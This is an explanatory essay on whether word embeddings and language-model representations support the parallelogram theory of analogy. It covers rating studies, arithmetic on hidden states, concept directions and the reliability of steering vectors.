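The first word a person thinks of may differ from the one they would judge best. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied both producing and judging answers in *Parallelograms Strike Back*, later revised as *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave 846 of the same problems to six language models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Each model answered every problem 40 times. The table shows how many of the answers each method placed in the top 0.1% of GloVe's vocabulary, or about 2,200 words.

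| Words ranked by | People's answers | Language models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the sum (parallelogram) | 78% | 86% |
| Closeness to the source word | 84% | 89% |
| Sadler and Shoben's rule | 80% | 85% |

Closeness to the source word does best for both people and language models. Language models aren't under time pressure, so Liu and colleagues doubt that haste explains the result. They think most strong analogies use a word that is close to the source and also has the right relation to it. Their example is queen, which has the right gender relation to king and shares its royalty. A word close to the source is also a reasonable guess when the relation is unclear.

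By average rank, the parallelogram looks much worse than closeness to the source word. It ranks people's answers about 27,000 positions lower and language models' answers about 13,000 lower. But Liu and colleagues warn that this average mostly reflects the answers that a method misses completely. Whether a missed answer comes 5,000th or 50,000th makes no practical difference, yet just 1% of the answers account for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80% of it for language models. Among the highest-ranked words, the parallelogram finds more of the answers than closeness does, but closeness is ahead by the 2,200th word.

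To find out which answers were good, the researchers recruited 390 people and excluded the 13% who failed attention checks. The rest rated 4,048 completed analogies based on SemEval problems for how similar the relation in the second pair was to that in the first. Answers from five of the six language models scored higher than people's answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

Liu and colleagues then tested what predicted the size of the models' lead on each problem. Their predictors were the differences between the models' answers and people's answers in word frequency, in closeness to the source word, and in how parallel their offsets were to the example pair's. The results are standardised coefficients (β), which give the change in the lead, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

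| Predictor (language models minus people) | β, all answers | β, most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel offsets | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| Closeness to the source word | −0.097 | −0.141 |
| Word frequency | −0.192 | −0.173 |

The models' lead was larger when their offsets were more parallel and their words rarer, and slightly smaller when their answers were closer to the source word. A second analysis replaced closeness with a score based on Sadler and Shoben's rule. In that analysis, parallelism had a β of 0.233 and the score had no significant effect. Closeness therefore predicts which answers people and models give, but raters tend to prefer answers with more parallel offsets, though the effect is modest.

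Most of the answers were close to the source word, with 84% of people's answers and 89% of the models' in the top 0.1% for closeness. The analysis compares close answers with slightly closer ones, so it doesn't show that a good answer can be far from the source word. Once a word is about royalty, being even more like king may not help. The raters' task also favoured direction, because they had to judge how similar two relations were. Their instructions gave chick : chicken and hen : rooster as a bad match, although all four words are about chickens.

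The ratings are also biased. For diary : person :: biography : ?, the language models always produced "subject", because a diary is about a person. People most often answered "author", because a person writes a diary, and raters preferred that answer. Liu and colleagues consider both readings legitimate and think raters tend to reward the more obvious one.

The language models' lead came from people's unusual answers rather than from the models giving better answers overall. People's most common answers made up 64% of their responses, compared with 85% for the models. Part of this difference is due to a setting that stopped the models from choosing unlikely words. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 were slightly worse. Parallel offsets still predicted which of these common answers raters preferred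 (last column of the table).

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the GloVe vectors to bring the sum closer to the fourth word of an analogy. The sum's closeness to an answer then correlated at 0.24 with the answer's rating, up from 0.16. The correlation for parallel offsets rose less, from 0.19 to 0.22. With the fine-tuned vectors, more of the answers from people and models also ranked near the top. These results support the idea that raters respond to something like a parallelogram, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

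The language models' better analogies don't seem to come from word vectors that form better parallelograms. Liu and colleagues extracted word vectors from several layers of the four models with public weights and measured how parallel the offsets were. These measurements predicted the ratings much less well (β between 0.03 and 0.09) than GloVe's did (β = 0.19). They were even less predictive when the models read the words as part of the whole analogy.

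However, a language model might represent a relation without storing it as the difference between two word vectors. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activity while it completes a few examples of a relation. After fine-tuning, the similarities between these vectors correlated with human judgements of how similar the relations are, at 0.79 and 0.83 in two experiments. Those judgements compare relations rather than rival answers to one problem, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' results.

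### How close should queen be to king?

In an exact parallelogram, queen − king equals woman − man, so queen should be as far from king as woman is from man. In the worked example from the Google News vectors, that distance is 0.68. The table compares three candidates with this ideal. "Kings" and "queen" are from Church's list, and the third is the made-up feminine word, unrelated to royalty, from the discussion of direction alone.

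| Candidate | Distance from king | Cosine of its offset with woman − man | Distance from the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answer | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| queen | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| kings | 0.76 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| Feminine word unrelated to royalty | 1.34 | 0.49 | 1.17 |

The distance from king to "kings" is closer to the right length than the distance from king to queen, but the offset is almost at right angles to woman − man. The made-up word has the best direction of the three, but it is twice as far from king as it should be, because replacing king with it changes much more than gender. Queen is the best only when distance and direction both count, as they do in Rumelhart and Abrahamson's model.

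A test of whether an embedding has a gender direction should therefore hold closeness to the source word constant. Closeness should count when judging whether queen is a good answer, because a word far from king probably differs from it in royalty as well as gender.

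## Do the same problems appear when directions are taken from language models?

Arithmetic on a language model's word vectors also tends to fail by returning one of the input words, although a suitable transformation of the vectors makes it much more accurate. Other researchers average the offsets of many word pairs instead of searching for the nearest word. They then need no rule to exclude the input words, but the average is the same no matter which first word is paired with which second word.

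### Three places to find a word vector

A language model such as GPT or Llama splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. One can take a vector for a word from three places:

- Token embeddings are a table with one fixed vector per token, much like word2vec's. The BERT and GPT-2 scores reported earlier come from such tables.
- Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes from the token embeddings, layer by layer. They take in information from the preceding text, so the same word has different hidden states in different sentences.
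- Output vectors are a table for making predictions. The larger the dot product of a token's output vector with the final hidden state, the more probable that token is as the next one.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) illustrates the difference with a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2's token embeddings, all four have the same vector, with strong components that Liu and Han label "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". In later layers the four vectors differ, and a component for water is among the strongest for one of the riverbanks. Similarly, a hidden state could distinguish a queen from the band Queen, while word2vec combines them in one vector.

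### Arithmetic on hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the parallelogram on hidden states from Llama-2-7b. They gave the model one word at a time after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries, and saved the hidden state at the end of the word. They then calculated Athens − Greece + China, for example, and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing.

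They expected raw hidden states to do poorly because these contain much more than meaning. To predict text, a model also has to represent that "boat" is lower-case, starts with b and rhymes with "coat". They therefore extracted only the meaning by using the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two types of attention head that copy earlier text. Concept induction heads copy the meanings of whole words, and token induction heads copy the literal tokens. Without the token induction heads, the model paraphrased text it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

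Two of a head's weight matrices, V and O, determine what it copies. Multiplying a hidden state by their product OV extracts the information that the head would pass on. Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up these products for the 80 heads that best copy meaning:

L = sum of OₕVₕ over the 80 heads

They then did the arithmetic with Lx in place of each hidden state x. Accuracy was 80% with this transformation and 47% without it. The heads' weights come from the model's ordinary training, so the researchers did not fit the transformation to the analogy questions.

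The transformation helped with capitals and with the family words in the Google set's gender relation. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. Token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as code : coding. Both types of head could turn a singular noun into a plural, but only token heads worked for search : searches, possibly because that ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. As a control, the researchers added up the matrices of all the heads, which did worse on most of the Google relations but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

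Feucht and colleagues did not expect opposites to work, because an offset that led both from possible to impossible and back again would have to equal its own negative. This is a good reason for opposites in general, but a weaker one for the Google set, where the negative word always comes second, as in likely : unlikely. A consistent offset for negation would be enough for those pairs.

### A short list of candidates

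The 80% isn't comparable with the accuracies in earlier sections, because the program chose only among the words in the task. The gender relation has 23 pairs, so the program had at most 46 candidates. "Monarch" and "kings", which rank fairly high for king − man + woman in an open search, were not among them.

However, the list still included the input words. In tasks that seem simple, such as forming present participles, the wrong answer was often an input word. Feucht and colleagues find these errors difficult to interpret, but the errors fit the earlier calculation. A short list removes most of the target's competitors but leaves the source word with its full advantage.

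The 80% accuracy is therefore good evidence about direction. If two offsets are more than 60° apart, the target can rank above the source word in at most one of the question's two forms (man : woman :: king : ? and king : queen :: man : ?), at least when the word vectors have similar lengths. If the test included both forms of every question, an accuracy of 80% requires at least 60% of the comparisons to involve offsets within 60° of each other, while an accuracy of 47% doesn't require any to.

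A made-up example shows how removing irrelevant information can have this effect. Suppose every offset in a relation has a shared part of length 1 and a pair-specific part of length 1.2. If the pair-specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, the cosine between two offsets is 1 / (1 + 1.2²) = 0.41, and the source word ranks above the target. Halving the length of the pair-specific parts raises the cosine to 1 / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.74, and the target then ranks higher.

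The word "subspaces" in the paper's title is slightly imprecise. A single head's matrix keeps at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, but the sum of 80 such matrices keeps all of them. In slides about the work, the Bau Lab (2026) therefore dropped the idea of a true "semantic subspace". However, keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions of L did not change accuracy, so the information needed for these analogies fits into a small part of the hidden state.

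Language models sometimes use this kind of arithmetic. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. In several tasks, including capitals and past tenses, a key step simply added a vector to the hidden state. This evidence differs from a nearest-neighbour score because it concerns how the model produces its own answer.

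### What else separates king from queen

Liu and Han examined the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B with independent component analysis (ICA). This method looks for directions along which the values are far from a bell curve, for example because a few tokens have very large values and most have values near zero. They labelled each direction by inspecting its highest-scoring tokens, then listed the five strongest directions for each word. The table gives the main ones for three pairs.

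| Pair | Shared | Only in the masculine word's list | Only in the feminine word's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | Royal | Letter K, word form, common tokens | Woman/Female, Letter Q |
| father, mother | Parent, child relations | Men/Male | Woman/Female, Birth/Pregnancy |
| actor, actress | Acting, film, creating | None reported | Woman/Female |

The offset from king to queen includes a change of first letter, which has nothing to do with gender and differs from pair to pair. Spelling may be one reason why offsets from language models predicted people's ratings less well than GloVe's did in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*.

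The gender components also differ. "Queen" and "actress" have a strong female component, but "king" and "actor" have no male component in their top five. If male and female are separate directions, going from "father" to "mother" removes one component and adds another, while going from "king" to "queen" only adds one. If the two directions are at right angles and the components are equally large, the offsets (−1, 1) and (0, 1) are 45° apart, even without any difference in spelling.

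This only suggests what goes wrong, since Liu and Han did not measure offsets or test analogies, and a male component could be sixth on king's list. The labels are also human interpretations, though the method's labels generally hold up. When a second expert wrote new test prompts for 127 labels of randomly chosen components, the results fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six.

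### Analogies between whole sentences

Researchers can easily write sentences that differ in just one respect, which is rare for pairs of words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, filled a template with 77 occupations and five verbs. They started from "the doctor will see the patient", subtracted "the doctor will help the student" and added "the lawyer will help the student". The right answer is "the lawyer will see the patient".

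To address earlier criticism of analogy tests, Zhang and McCoy allowed the input sentences as answers and searched all 29,645 sentences the template can produce. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the offsets for analogous changes had an average cosine of 0.89. This corresponds to an angle of about 27°, far below the 60° at which the source and target tie for closest match.

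They also trained small neural networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers and tested analogies between the sequences. The target was the nearest vector 99.2% of the time, again with the inputs allowed as answers. The candidates were all the sequences that appeared in the test questions, at most 4,000 for each network and task.

Zhang and McCoy explain the result by treating each vector as approximately a sum of terms, one for each item in its position, such as "doctor as subject". Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" changes one term, and subtracting one vector from the other cancels the rest, so the offset is the same in every sentence. This is much like the attribute model in which king − man + woman exactly equals queen.

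These experiments are a useful check on the unrestricted test because they indicate that vectors can pass it when the items differ in exactly one part. But the researchers built that property into the sentences and sequences. King and queen differ in more than gender, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Concept directions from averaged pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept direction without ranking any words in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They consider gender to be represented as a direction in a model's output vectors if the offsets between all pairs that differ only in gender, such as woman − man and queen − king, point the same way. Lee and colleagues treat this as one of several current meanings of the "linear representation hypothesis".

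In a language model, such an offset has a direct effect on predictions. Let λ be the final hidden state and γ(w) the output vector of the word w. The probability of w is proportional to e^(λ · γ(w)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The offset from king to queen determines which contexts favour queen over king. If that offset is parallel to woman − man, the same component of λ also favours woman over man.

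Real offsets are never exactly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging:

concept direction = mean of (γ(bᵢ*) − γ(bᵢ))

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether word pairs for the same concept share a direction in Llama-2-7b. It covers 27 concepts, with most of the word pairs taken from BATS. For each pair, the paper calculates the direction from all the other pairs, so that the pair's own offset isn't compared with an average that includes it, and measures how far that offset extends along the direction. It measures 100,000 random word pairs in the same way. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs extended much further along the direction than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats.

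The samples are small because each word has to be a single token. For example, Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no output vector for the whole word. This requirement left 11 pairs for gender and four for pronouns and their possessives.

The method also requires choosing how to measure angles. Stretching all the output vectors in some direction and shrinking the hidden states to compensate leaves every dot product λ · γ(w), and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Exactly parallel offsets remain parallel, but an angle of 64° can grow or shrink. The same is true in principle of word2vec, whose training also depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors.

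Park and colleagues choose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be at right angles. Ordinary angles gave similar results in Llama 2 but not in a newer model, Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This objection concerns the angles between concepts and does not settle whether the pairs within one concept share a direction.

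### Are random pairs a good enough comparison?

No program picks an answer in this method, so the exclusion rule doesn't arise, and neither does the source word's advantage. But random pairs leave the problem described earlier, that the words may merely form two separate groups. It is especially serious here because the average offset doesn't depend on the pairing:

mean of (bᵢ* − bᵢ) = mean of bᵢ* − mean of bᵢ

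Shuffling the capitals among the countries doesn't change the mean of either group, so the concept direction stays the same. The offsets' average projection onto that direction also stays the same, or nearly the same when each pair is left out in turn.

The earlier model with two clusters shows how misleading this comparison can be. Suppose the centres of the countries and the capitals are a distance of 1 apart, and each capital is paired with a country arbitrarily. With 15 pairs, the number Park and colleagues used for capitals, the offsets would extend about 0.94 along the direction estimated from the other 14. If words spread evenly in all directions in 4,096 dimensions, offsets between random words would extend 0 along that direction on average, and would typically differ from that by only about 0.02. The result would look like overwhelming evidence for a shared direction, even though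 the pairs are arbitrary.

Shuffled pairs are therefore necessary, but adding them to the same graphs would not be enough, because their average offset would be almost identical to that of the real pairs. Shuffling changes the lengths of the offsets and how much they vary, so the comparison needs a measure that reflects this, such as the cosines used to measure pairing consistency. Without that comparison, Park and colleagues' results support a general difference between masculine and feminine words, but they are weaker evidence for the definition, which requires the offset of each pair to point the same way.

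The one failure also fits this interpretation. Countries and capitals form two distinct groups, as do singular and plural nouns, but things and parts probably don't, because parts such as seats are also things.

### Changing what the model predicts

A difference between groups may be enough for some purposes. Park and colleagues converted the gender direction into a vector that they could add to a hidden state, then added it after the words "Long live the". The table shows the most probable next word as they added more of the vector, and the results for two other prompts.

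| Prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

"Em" is the start of words such as "emperor". This test resembles the unrestricted one, since the model could still have chosen "king". Adding the vector also left the choice between "king" and "King" unchanged, so its effect was fairly specific to gender. However, the researchers could vary the size of the step. In the third prompt, "queen" never came first, and larger steps led to "woman". Larger steps have a similar effect in word2vec.

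*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out two limits of defining concepts by word pairs. One pair can stand for several concepts, and a concept like truthfulness has no obvious word pairs. For such concepts, researchers often compare the hidden states of longer texts and add the average difference, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden states.

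Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun recorded the model's hidden state after an answer that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't, then averaged the differences over 250 questions. On new questions, adding the resulting vector made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

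Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the individual differences were more parallel to their average. Braun notes that the pairing affects how parallel the differences are, but not the steering vector. The two texts in each pair differ only in the answer, so they are better matched than most word pairs.

Even so, the results don't show whether steering depends on the pairs differing in a consistent direction or on the two groups of hidden states being well separated. Behaviours with more parallel differences also had less overlap between the two groups along the steering vector, and this separation predicted steering success too. Comparing sets of pairs with equal separation but more or less parallel differences would help to distinguish the two explanations.

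Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, examples and a final answer. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was clearly better at steering than the others. Some vectors were almost at right angles to each other but changed the model's answers by similar amounts on average, so more than one direction can steer the same behaviour.
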